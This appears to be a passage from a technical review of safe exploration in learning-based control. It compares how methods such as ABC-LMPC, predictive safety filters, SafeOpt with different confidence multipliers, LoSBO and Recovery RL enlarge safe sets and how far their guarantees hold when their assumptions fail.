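Thananjeyan and colleagues write that any exploration cost could be used, but they implemented only distances. They used the distance between positions for the point mass, the distance between tip positions for the arm, and the difference in angle for the pendulum. In the appendix, they refine the method by starting each excursion from a state in the safe set that is already close to the target. They did not test a bonus for uncertainty or novelty.

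The dynamics and the constraints were already known, so an uncertainty bonus would have had nothing to measure. A novelty term, such as the distance from the nearest recorded state, could have been used.

Excursions that only minimise distance can get stuck, as the car does in front of the wall. The researchers note that the method also needs a suitable distance measure and a path from the goal back to the desired start along which the machine can always return.

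### Why linear systems are easier

The idea of moving the start came from a method for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and input plus a disturbance. In *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems*, Rosolia and Borrelli (2019) let the user choose a direction and started each iteration from the farthest feasible state in that direction. They could compute this state exactly, so they did not need excursions.

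Linearity also lets the controller start from states between the recorded ones. If it can bring the system to its target from two states, it can do so from their midpoint by applying the average of the two inputs. The safe set can therefore include all the points between its members, called their convex hull. This fails when there is an obstacle, because the midpoint of two safe states may lie inside it.

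Rosolia and Borrelli tested the method on a double integrator whose position had to stay between −10 and 10. The controller planned only three steps ahead and had no demonstrations. Its starting position moved from −2.00 in the first iteration to −5.46, −6.86, −9.35 and then −9.90. It could not start any closer to −10 because a disturbance could shift the position by up to 0.1.

Unlike Thananjeyan and colleagues, they measured how far their sampled safe set was from being invariant. With a set built from 100 runs, about 3.6% of the states in new simulations fell outside it. With 1,000 runs, about 0.3% did. If these exits were independent, a trajectory of 20 states would leave the 100-run set at least once about half the time. The feasibility proof no longer covers the next step after an exit, although leaving the set does not itself violate a constraint.

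*ABC-LMPC* used five runs per iteration. Its figures don't transfer directly, because the method also treats the area around each recorded state as safe, which makes exits from the safe set rarer but the set less reliable. A similar measurement on the point mass would have been easy to make and would be more informative about the guarantee than the number of violations.

### Staying safe without a feasible plan

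Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, enlarge the domain for a different purpose. Their controller is a filter for inputs proposed by any learning program. It looks for a plan that begins with the proposed input and ends in a known safe set. If it finds none, it changes the input as little as possible.

Each time the filter finds a plan, the plan's starting state can join the set where later plans may end, along with all states between such starting states. Later plans can then end anywhere in this larger set, so the machine can start from farther away.

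This growing set need not be invariant, so the filter can lose feasibility. The machine might follow a safe route that leaves the set for a while, and at some point on that route there may be no new plan short enough to return. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore have the filter store the last feasible plan, follow it to its end and then hand over to the controller for the original safe set. They prove that the machine satisfies every constraint from any start that has a feasible plan or lies in that original set, even if the filter finds no new plan for many steps. They also give a stricter version in which the end set is invariant and the filter always stays feasible.

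So a controller that starts from a new state can stay safe without staying feasible, provided that its first plan was sound. While it is infeasible, it isn't free to explore, because it has to follow the old plan.

The 2018 tests used a mass on a spring with a damper, and a model whose parameters were wrong by 20%. The proposed inputs mixed slow and fast oscillations to yield informative data. Without the filter, the system would have violated a constraint within the first few steps. In a second run, the enlarged set covered a large part of the permitted states after 115 steps.

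Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, extended the filter to springs of unknown stiffness. The controller rules out stiffness values as measurements contradict them. A plan that was safe for all the old values is also safe for those that remain, so the domain can only grow. To measure the domain, the researchers drew 100,000 random states and estimated how much of the space had a feasible plan. As a share of all states within the constraints, the results for chains of masses were:

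| | Before learning | After learning the springs | With the enlarged end set as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 masses | 62% | 75% | 79% |
| 8 masses | 24% | 48% | 53% |

In this example, most of the growth came from learning the dynamics and little from reusing old plans. In *ABC-LMPC*, all growth comes from reusing old plans, because the model is exact from the beginning. Random sampling also tests a domain better than a series of chosen starts, since the states aren't selected for being easy. But Didier and colleagues only checked that plans existed at the sampled states, and they started all their simulations from the origin.

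### When the model is learned too

Thananjeyan and colleagues left learned dynamics to future work. Several groups have since combined a growing safe set with a learned model, and feasibility has proved harder to maintain.

The theory carries over best. Prajapat and colleagues proved in 2025 that their controller stays feasible while it learns the dynamics. The proof again reuses the old plan, which stays valid under new data because the controller never readmits a model that the data have ruled out. *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (2025) proves a similar result using neural networks instead of stored trajectories. Both proofs share a condition with the proof for *ABC-LMPC*. The first requires the controller to start in the initial safe set, and the second assumes that each iteration begins with a solvable problem.

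In experiments, the safe set can shrink. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) used learning MPC with camera images as input. Neural networks predicted both the motion and whether a state belonged to the safe set. In one navigation task, the controller earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. In another the threshold was 50, and in a third no number of demonstrations was enough.

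With few demonstrations, the robot often failed to reach its goal. Retraining on these failures made the network classify more states as unsafe, which made the next attempt more conservative. This cycle repeated until, after 50 updates, the safe set had almost vanished and the robot stayed at its starting position. The proof that the domain never shrinks requires every old trajectory to stay in the set, and retraining a network on new data doesn't guarantee this.

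Quessy and colleagues' remedy, optimistic forgetting, deletes the most recent 25 episodes from the training data if they went badly. With it, the robot learned the first task from 25 demonstrations and the third from 125. This could be a problem for a safe learner, though, because some of the deleted episodes may have gone badly in states that really were dangerous.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) account more carefully for model uncertainty in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*. Their filter, UPSi, uses several neural networks and allows a plan only through states and actions where the networks largely agree. After each episode, UPSi adds the regions that successful plans passed through to the region where plans may end. In theory, this is sound as long as more data never make the model worse where it was already good.

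The version they tested is less strict. It stores the states from which the filter found good plans, removes outliers and draws a simple shape around the rest. The researchers warn that someone must check by hand whether this shape is cautious enough. They also note that the original fallback controller may not work everywhere in the enlarged region, so the filter no longer relies on it at the end of a backup plan. In theory, by contrast, each state that *ABC-LMPC* adds to the safe set comes with a controller that has already handled it.

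In eight runs each on a simulated pendulum, a cart with a pole and a drone, UPSi violated constraints much less often than an earlier filter based on neural networks. It usually found a feasible plan, and did so more often than the earlier filter. But violations still occurred, and when no feasible plan existed, UPSi had to fall back on old plans and relaxed constraints. These experiments are the closest recent counterpart to *ABC-LMPC* with learned dynamics, but they did not move the start to a chosen new state.

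### Starts outside the expected region

*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) uses recorded trajectories to estimate the set of starting states from which a system can avoid danger or reach a target safely. It needs a Lipschitz constant for the unknown dynamics, and it also considers how to design safe experiments that enlarge the set. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) does not need that constant and aims for sets that are correct with a chosen probability. This result assumes a Gaussian process model and noise-free measurements.

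Such a set would show in advance whether a new starting state is acceptable, which the feasibility proofs do not. An MPC controller can also check one state at a time by trying to plan from it. This check is enough for a parked robot, which can stay parked if planning fails, but it doesn't help a robot that is already moving.

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) provides the clearest test of unfamiliar starts. The researchers trained a neural network to steer a system past obstacles to a target from a given region of starts. They then enlarged the region by three different amounts and simulated 1,000 runs for each, with many of the starts outside the original region. From these runs they certified, with 99.9% confidence, that a further run from each enlarged region would be safe and reach the target. From one start outside the original region,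 an optimisation-based controller found no valid input, while the network steered the system to the target.

A thousand runs from randomly drawn starts are much stronger evidence than five runs from a start that has passed a check. But the enlargements were modest, and the network handled them by generalising a little beyond its training, without exploring for that purpose. A certificate of this kind also covers only starts drawn in the same way as the tested ones, so it gives little information about the worst-case starts in the region.

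Generalisation can also fail. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used eight safe learning algorithms to train policies that manage diabetes in simulated patients. Policies that had met their constraints in training often violated them on new patients. This is a harder test than a new starting state, because a new patient changes the dynamics, but it shows that meeting constraints in training can be weak evidence of safety in other conditions.

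### The experiment that is missing

None of these tests compares exploration costs by the new starting states they make possible. *ABC-LMPC* used only distance, and the earlier tests of uncertainty and information bonuses measured the size of the safe set, the reward or the number of samples. The closest work in learning MPC is *MM-LMPC* (2026), which studies routes instead of starting states. In a task with eight routes past three obstacles, standard learning MPC mostly refined a long route that happened to have a low cost at first. *MM-LMPC* keeps separate data for different routes and uses a bandit rule, which balances trying neglected options against repeating the best one. How a learning controller explores clearly affects what it can eventually do, but this doesn't show which exploration cost lets it start from the most states.

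A direct comparison would use one controller with one initial safe set, one condition for returning and one budget of steps. The dynamics would have to be unknown at first, or an uncertainty bonus would have nothing to reduce. Only the exploration cost would change between versions:

- distance to a desired start
- minus the model's total standard deviation along the excursion
- minus the distance from the nearest recorded state
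- minus the information gained about which other states allow a return
- zero, so that any excursion that comes back is as good as any other

The researchers would choose a list of starting states for testing before learning began and withhold it from the exploration algorithm. They would choose from all the states where a controller with perfect knowledge could complete the task, including states with awkward speeds. Every few iterations, they would run the planner from each test state, then run the machine from the states where the planner found a solution.

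The share of test starting states for which the controller finds a solution would measure how large the domain had become. The share of runs that later lost feasibility or broke a constraint would show how reliable that domain was. An exploration cost could do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a cost that favors reaching distant states quickly might let the controller find solutions from many starting states while relying on a poor model.

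The distance cost would need several targets, because it would look very good on test starts near its target and perhaps poor everywhere else. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs fail, each version would need about 300 runs without a failure, three times as many as *ABC-LMPC* had for each target. Since some of these runs would begin at states where the planner is wrong, the experiment would have to start in a simulator.

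## Do the guarantees hold when their assumptions do not?

A planner can be wrong about a state even when its proof is correct, because the proof assumes that the confidence bounds contain the truth, and someone has to choose how wide those bounds are. The theory of full exploration also assumes that the machine can approach the edge of its safe set and return. Many recent controllers replace proven bounds with neural networks. When one of these assumptions fails, the learner may only stop exploring too early, or it may crash.

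### How wide the bounds have to be

The bounds lie β standard deviations above and below the estimate. In their 2024 work on safe exploration with known dynamics, Prajapat and colleagues take the multiplier from the formula

β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/p)).

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, γ is the most information the measurements could have provided, and p is the allowed probability that the bounds fail anywhere, at any time. B is an upper limit on the complexity of the safety function, measured by its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is the family of functions that can be built from the kernel.

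The norm is larger for functions that take large values or change quickly. If a function equals 1 at one place and −1 at another, its norm is at least √(2/(1 − k)), where k is the kernel value between the two places. This lower bound is about 1.4 for places far apart (k = 0) and about 4.5 for close neighbours (k = 0.9).

With a complexity bound of 2, a noise level of 0.1, an information gain of 10 and a failure probability of 0.05, the multiplier is 2 + 0.4 × √14 ≈ 3.5. At a point with an estimated safety value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the lower bound is 0.5 − 3.5 × 0.2 = −0.2, so the learner may not go there. But Prajapat and colleagues fixed the multiplier at about 1.73 in their simulations, which would raise the lower bound to 0.15 and make the same point count as safe.

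Prajapat and colleagues multiply the standard deviation by √β and set β to 3, which gives the value 1.73. They cite earlier papers that also set β to 3, but in one of them, the 2019 GoOSE paper by Turchetta and colleagues, β itself multiplies the standard deviation. This difference in notation is enough to change the decision, because a multiplier of 3 would give a lower bound of −0.1 and rule the point out.

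The theoretical value also depends on which theorem the designer uses. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) quotes a sharper formula with √2 in place of 4. It gives 2.53, and the point just misses certification, with a lower bound of −0.006. But that theorem requires the noise variance assumed in the model to be at least 1, which would increase the standard deviation here. The formula that Prajapat and colleagues used in 2025 for unknown dynamics works with the true noise level, and gives 2 + √26 ≈ 7.1 if the data have provided 10 units of information.

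A multiplier of 1.73 isn't absurd. If the Gaussian process described the world exactly, a value 2.5 standard deviations above zero would be unsafe only about 0.6% of the time. But the same multiplier admits points with a 4% chance of being unsafe, and a learner may visit many of them. The theoretical multiplier has to cover every point throughout the run, for any function within the complexity bound.

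### Why nobody knows the complexity bound

Most of the 3.5 in the example comes from B. If the true norm were 10 instead of 2, the multiplier would have to be 11.5. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns an engineer's knowledge of a machine into a number. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) also calls the bound hard to set and concludes that SafeOpt with any fixed value for it has no formal safety guarantee.

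Measurements are of limited use for estimating the true function's norm. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that the function is likely to change most sharply in the unsafe region, where the learner takes no measurements. They give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a constant at every step. The system settles if the constant is 0.9999 but diverges exponentially if it is 1.0001. Performance therefore changes slowly across the stable settings and drops sharply just beyond them. A model fitted only to safe measurements misses this drop, so its norm tends to be lower than the true function's.

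### Safe optimisation with the wrong bound

Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong bound. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 measurements per run and an allowed failure probability of 1%. Apart from the multiplier, they gave SafeOpt everything it needed, including the right kernel and a slightly cautious Lipschitz constant computed from the true function. The last row of the table shows LoSBO, an alternative they propose.

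| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, complexity bound 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, complexity bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, complexity bound 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
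| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Final performance is how far the chosen setting lies above the safety threshold, as a share of the most that was possible.

With the bound set at a quarter of its true value, the average violation rate is still below the permitted 1%, but the rate for the worst function is more than 13 times that limit. The worst-function column is the one to compare with the 1%, because the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. An engineer has one machine, which corresponds to one of these functions, and can't tell in advance which one.

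Setting the bound very high also causes problems, because it keeps more runs from starting. The correct bound kept three runs in ten from starting, and doubling it kept two in three from starting. Tokmak and colleagues found the same pattern on a function with a norm of 5, where SafeOpt failed with a bound of 1 and missed the best setting with a bound of 25. In their simulated robot tasks, a low bound caused frequent violations, including crashes of a lunar lander, and a high one mostly led to very cautious exploration or an early stop.

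### Ways to do without the bound

LoSBO bases safety on two numbers that engineers can interpret more easily, a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. It uses the rule from the rover's track, with the reading y minus E as the lower bound, so every setting within distance d is safe if

y − E − L·d ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. This holds with certainty if both numbers are right. The Gaussian process only chooses the next measurement, so the researchers could keep the popular multiplier of 2 without endangering anything. They recommend considering twice the true error limit for E, because an unlucky reading at a safe setting could otherwise fall below the threshold and set off a needless emergency stop.

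This shifts the problem to choosing L. The tests in which LoSBO stayed safe used an L that the researchers computed from the true function. For a real machine, they suggest using physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and they warn against estimating L from trials on the machine, since those trials would already have to be safe. Too large a value also limits exploration. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* reports that exploration ended early in its pendulum and double-integrator tests when the constants were too large. No theorem shows that LoSBO explores everything it safely could, and its designers suspect there are cases where it would not.

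Murali and colleagues' rover had no violations on the Martian map, but they used the same Lipschitz constant, 0.08, for that terrain as for their randomly generated grid. The lack of violations therefore doesn't show that the terrain satisfied the Lipschitz assumption.

Tokmak and colleagues still use the norm, but estimate it during the run. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the data so far, computes the norm of each, and picks one of the largest values. A statistical theorem determines how many of the largest norms it can ignore, nearly 80 with their settings. A neural network provides a second estimate as a precaution. The algorithm also works with smaller regions around the measured points, where the function may be smoother than it is overall.

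In a test on 200 functions, the norm estimate was too low only twice. On a real pendulum, the algorithm tuned two controller settings over 30 iterations, and every trial was safe. However, the settings used in the experiments guarantee safety with only about 89% probability, because the norm estimate may fail 10% of the time and the confidence bounds another 1%. The theorem behind that figure itself holds with only 99% confidence.

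The theorem also assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can sample from the true function's distribution, so this assumption amounts to a prior belief about the function. It is an improvement because it lets the bound respond to data, but a machine whose function drops unusually sharply outside its safe region could still violate the assumption. Tests on 200 functions could not show how often that happens, because those functions were also random combinations of kernels.

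*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* is a recent exception to the habit of fixing the multiplier. Its experiments use the theoretical formula with a complexity bound of 20 for each state variable, so the multiplier is above 20. The pendulum could still explore, though its readings were almost noiseless and one set of runs started with 400 measurements. This shows that a valid multiplier need not stop exploration. But the researchers obtained the bound of 20 from noise-free samples of the model error that the controller was supposed to learn, and they leave finding such a bound in practice to other work.

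### A pendulum that cannot turn back

A machine can also be unable to explore even when its bounds are right. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can rotate only anticlockwise, with an unknown obstacle somewhere on the circle. The pendulum starts at a safe position and certifies an arc ahead of it. To gather more information about the obstacle, it has to move towards the end of that arc, but by the time it detects the obstacle, it can no longer avoid a collision.

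The return requirement prevents the crash. If the safe set that the pendulum must return to is its starting position, the only way back is all the way round the circle. Most of the circle is uncertified, so no plan passes the check and the pendulum stays where it is, whether or not there is an obstacle.

This breaks the proof that exploration is complete, because the proof requires the lower bound to be zero at the edge of the region the learner can visit and return from. The pendulum's region ends at its starting position, where the lower bound can be well above zero and the interval already narrow. In that case the algorithm stops, even though it may have missed part of the safe set.

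If this condition fails, the safety guarantee still holds and only performance suffers. The failure is also easier to foresee than a wrong complexity bound. Prajapat and colleagues show that the condition holds for machines that can steer to any nearby state without straying far, including cars, wheeled robots and drones. When the dynamics are known, as their 2024 method assumes, an engineer can check the condition before the first experiment.

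### Safe behaviour on the far side of unsafe behaviour

A robot approaching a ditch might stop at the edge if it moves slowly, jump across if it moves fast, and fall in at any speed in between. The slow and fast policies are both safe, but a learner that starts slow and increases the speed a little at a time has to pass through the speeds at which the robot falls.

Prajapat and colleagues (2025) therefore promise only to find the connected part of the set of safe policies. A policy belongs to this part if the learner can change it gradually into one already certified, with every policy along the way safe by a margin of ε. They write that no method restricted to safe policies can discover the rest. With a better model of the ditch, the learner could in principle certify the jump without trying the speeds in between, just as the assumed pattern let it certify the ground beyond the pit.

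Even when every assumption holds, a theorem may guarantee nearly the best performance only among policies connected to the known safe set, while a much better policy remains out of reach. Comparing the result with the true optimum would reveal this gap, but that comparison is possible only in a simulator.

*GoSafe* (2021) gets around the limit by interrupting bad experiments. It first explores like SafeOpt until it can find nothing better. It then tries controller settings away from the certified region, with a backup controller ready to take over. If the backup takes over, the algorithm records a reward and a safety value of zero for that setting.

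On a real rotary pendulum, *GoSafe* found a better controller than SafeOpt could have reached, and the pole never dropped over multiple runs. In two runs, a less cautious method reached that optimum in 28 and 18 iterations, much faster than *GoSafe*, but failed 10 and 7 times.

Interrupting a trial works for a pole that tips gradually because the backup controller can catch it. It wouldn't help the robot at the ditch, which has nothing to push against once it is in the air. Whether an isolated safe region is reachable therefore depends on how late in the trial a controller can still prevent damage.

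### Learned substitutes for a certificate

Nobody has a Lipschitz constant or a suitable kernel for a robot that sees through a camera, so designers often train a neural network to recognise danger. In Recovery RL (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020), the network estimates the discounted probability of a future constraint violation. One policy pursues the task. If the estimate for its next action is above a threshold, a second policy takes over and steers away from danger. The states where this happens form the learned recovery zone.

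Discounting limits how early the network can warn of a crash. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2, and a robot is certain to crash in ten steps if it carries on. Its risk score is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, so the task policy stays in control. The score doesn't pass the threshold until seven steps before the crash. A slow robot may still have time to stop, but a fast car may not. An invariant set would rule out in advance the case where the car can't stop in time.

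The network also has to learn to recognize violations. Recovery RL trains it on earlier data that include violations, so someone must first cause them deliberately or in a simulator. In its tests, Recovery RL achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation, and three times as many on a physical robot. The ratio of successes to violations is a useful measure only when the machine can survive some violations, whereas the certified methods aim for none.

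LS3, by Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), applies safe sets to images. It compresses each image into a short list of numbers and trains a classifier to recognise states from which the robot has previously completed its task. Each plan must end in a state that the classifier accepts. This resembles the sampled safe set of *ABC-LMPC*, except that a network determines which unvisited states are similar enough to visited ones. LS3 learned simulated tasks and a physical cable-routing task from earlier successes and constraint violations. Its safe set has not been proven invariant, and later learning can damage such a set, as it did in the experiments by Quessy and colleagues.

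Another substitute is the disagreement within an ensemble of networks, but networks trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. If five networks all predict a collision cost near zero for an unfamiliar manoeuvre, the estimated uncertainty is low, whatever the true cost.

The network version of *ActSafe* and UPSi, the ensemble-based filter from 2026, both made violations less frequent but did not eliminate them. The Gaussian process version of *ActSafe* had no violations while exploring, but its tasks were easier, so the networks may not explain the difference.

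Like Recovery RL, SOOPER uses separate task and cautious policies, but it also has a proof. Its race-car results and those of Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning concern average cost, so they can't be compared with counts of individual violations. None of these experiments tested a learned recovery zone and a certified safe set on the same machine with the same data. The available results support using learned substitutes to make violations rarer, but not to replace a certificate where even one violation is unacceptable.

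### Has practice been safer than the theory?

Defenders of fixed multipliers reply that the theoretical constants are far too cautious and that their machines have stayed safe without them. Prajapat and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.73 and saw no violations in their unicycle robot tests. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 on a real quadrotor. Fiedler and colleagues accept that such values can be useful in practice, and their results table shows that many runs never start when the correct bound is used.

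Accidents should be rarer than failures of the bounds, because a false bound does harm only if it is too optimistic at a place the learner relies on. In a separate test with a multiplier of 2, Fiedler and colleagues found that the true function left the bounds at one or more points in about 27% of data sets. Under 4% of the SafeOpt runs with the same multiplier had a violation. This difference is consistent with the argument, but the set-ups differed, and SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant gave it some extra protection.

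However, the experiments with no violations are weaker evidence than they look. Prajapat and colleagues drew their safety functions from a Gaussian process, for which a fixed multiplier is most likely to work. Small experiments also miss moderate risks. At an average violation rate of 3.95%, five runs, each on a different randomly chosen function, would all be safe about 82% of the time. A researcher could easily report no violations for a method that fails in more than a quarter of runs on some other function.

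Valid bounds can be much wider than the common fixed ones. Their formulas give a multiplier larger than the function's norm, so for the test functions in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), which have a norm of 10, the multiplier is more than five times the usual value of 2. The paper answers the complaint about caution by saying that newer valid bounds are only slightly wider, but this can't be true in general. Defenders of the fixed bounds are right that such wide bounds can make an algorithm too cautious to be useful.

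LoSBO did better, with no violations and the highest final performance in the table. When a reliable Lipschitz constant and error limit are available, the designer can base the safety check on them and choose the multiplier freely, so there is little reason to accept the risk of a fixed multiplier.

When the guarantees aren't available, the choice of multiplier depends on how serious a failure would be. A fixed multiplier is reasonable for a laboratory robot that someone can pick up and restart, because the designer can adjust it after a few falls. For a patient receiving nerve stimulation or a rover on Mars, the multiplier has to be right before the first trial, and success on other machines is little evidence that it is.
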